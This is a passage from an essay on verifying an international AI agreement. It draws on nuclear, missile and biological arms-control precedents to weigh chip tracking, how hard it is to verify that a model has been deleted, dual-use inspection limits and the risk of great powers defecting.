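The physical side of AI resembles the technologies in the more successful cases. Advanced chips come from only a few factories and large data centres are hard to hide, so members could count chips as the INF inspectors counted missiles. But Iraq's record shows the risk of relying on suppliers. According to Reiter, Iraq obtained centrifuge technology from West Germany and uranium from Brazil, Portugal and Niger in the 1980s, despite years of public suspicion about its aims.

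Inspectors could also lose track of AI chips, as they did with Iran's uranium. Inspectors who have followed every chip since it left the factory know where each one is. If a government shuts them out for a year, they won't know what happened to the chips in that time, even after they return. The members would then have to search for hidden chips again.

AI models differ from the weapons in these cases because inspectors can't confirm that a model is gone. INF inspectors could watch a missile burn and know that there was one fewer, but a government that deletes a model in front of inspectors may have kept a copy on a pocket-sized drive. It would still need chips to run the copy, so an agreement has to rely on controlling chips.

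Slow detection did less harm in the past because the technology changed slowly. Five years after Russia began testing its missile, it still needed missiles and launchers to gain anything from the violation. In the earlier example of falling compute requirements, a one-year training run that takes 79,000 H100s today would take only about 325 after five years, so a detection time that was tolerable for missiles could be too long for AI.

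AI also differs from nuclear technology in its civilian uses. In the same volume as Mueller, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and reach into so much of the economy that inspectors could not check one without learning secrets about the other. Nuclear technology was easier to inspect, they argue, because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's conventional forces. They therefore consider an IAEA for AI fundamentally flawed. The Soviet biological programme, which was hidden among real medical research, may be a closer precedent than any nuclear one.

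An exclusive project would avoid part of this problem, because any large training run outside it would be a violation whatever its purpose. But inspectors would still have to enter the buildings where chips ran existing models. Vaynman and Volpe prefer a narrower agreement, in which leading states and companies would make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on separate hardware. They point out that the superpowers once made nuclear missiles easier to tell from space rockets by putting them in remote underground silos. Their proposal might make weapons easier to limit, but it would not stop a government from building a more advanced model.

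Great powers are the most likely to defect from an AI agreement, and arms control has been least successful at stopping them. Nobody forced the Soviet Union to end its biological weapons programme or Russia to scrap its missile. Neither the United States nor China depends on the other the way South Korea and Taiwan depended on Washington.

How hard they would be to restrain also depends on how much they could gain by defecting. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume, doubts that AGI would let a state safely attack a nuclear power. An attacker could not test a disarming strike in advance, and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right, an AI breakout would give a less decisive advantage, and a great power would have less reason to attempt one. But its nuclear weapons would also protect it from punishment if it did. Mueller adds that leaders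 act on what they believe AGI can do, so a government that disagreed with Fearon might still defect.

Vaynman and Volpe draw a lesson from Iran, which found its later nuclear work much harder to hide because it had accepted inspections before it began seeking a weapons capability. Governments that intend to limit AI could likewise start registering chips now, while few of them have anything to conceal.
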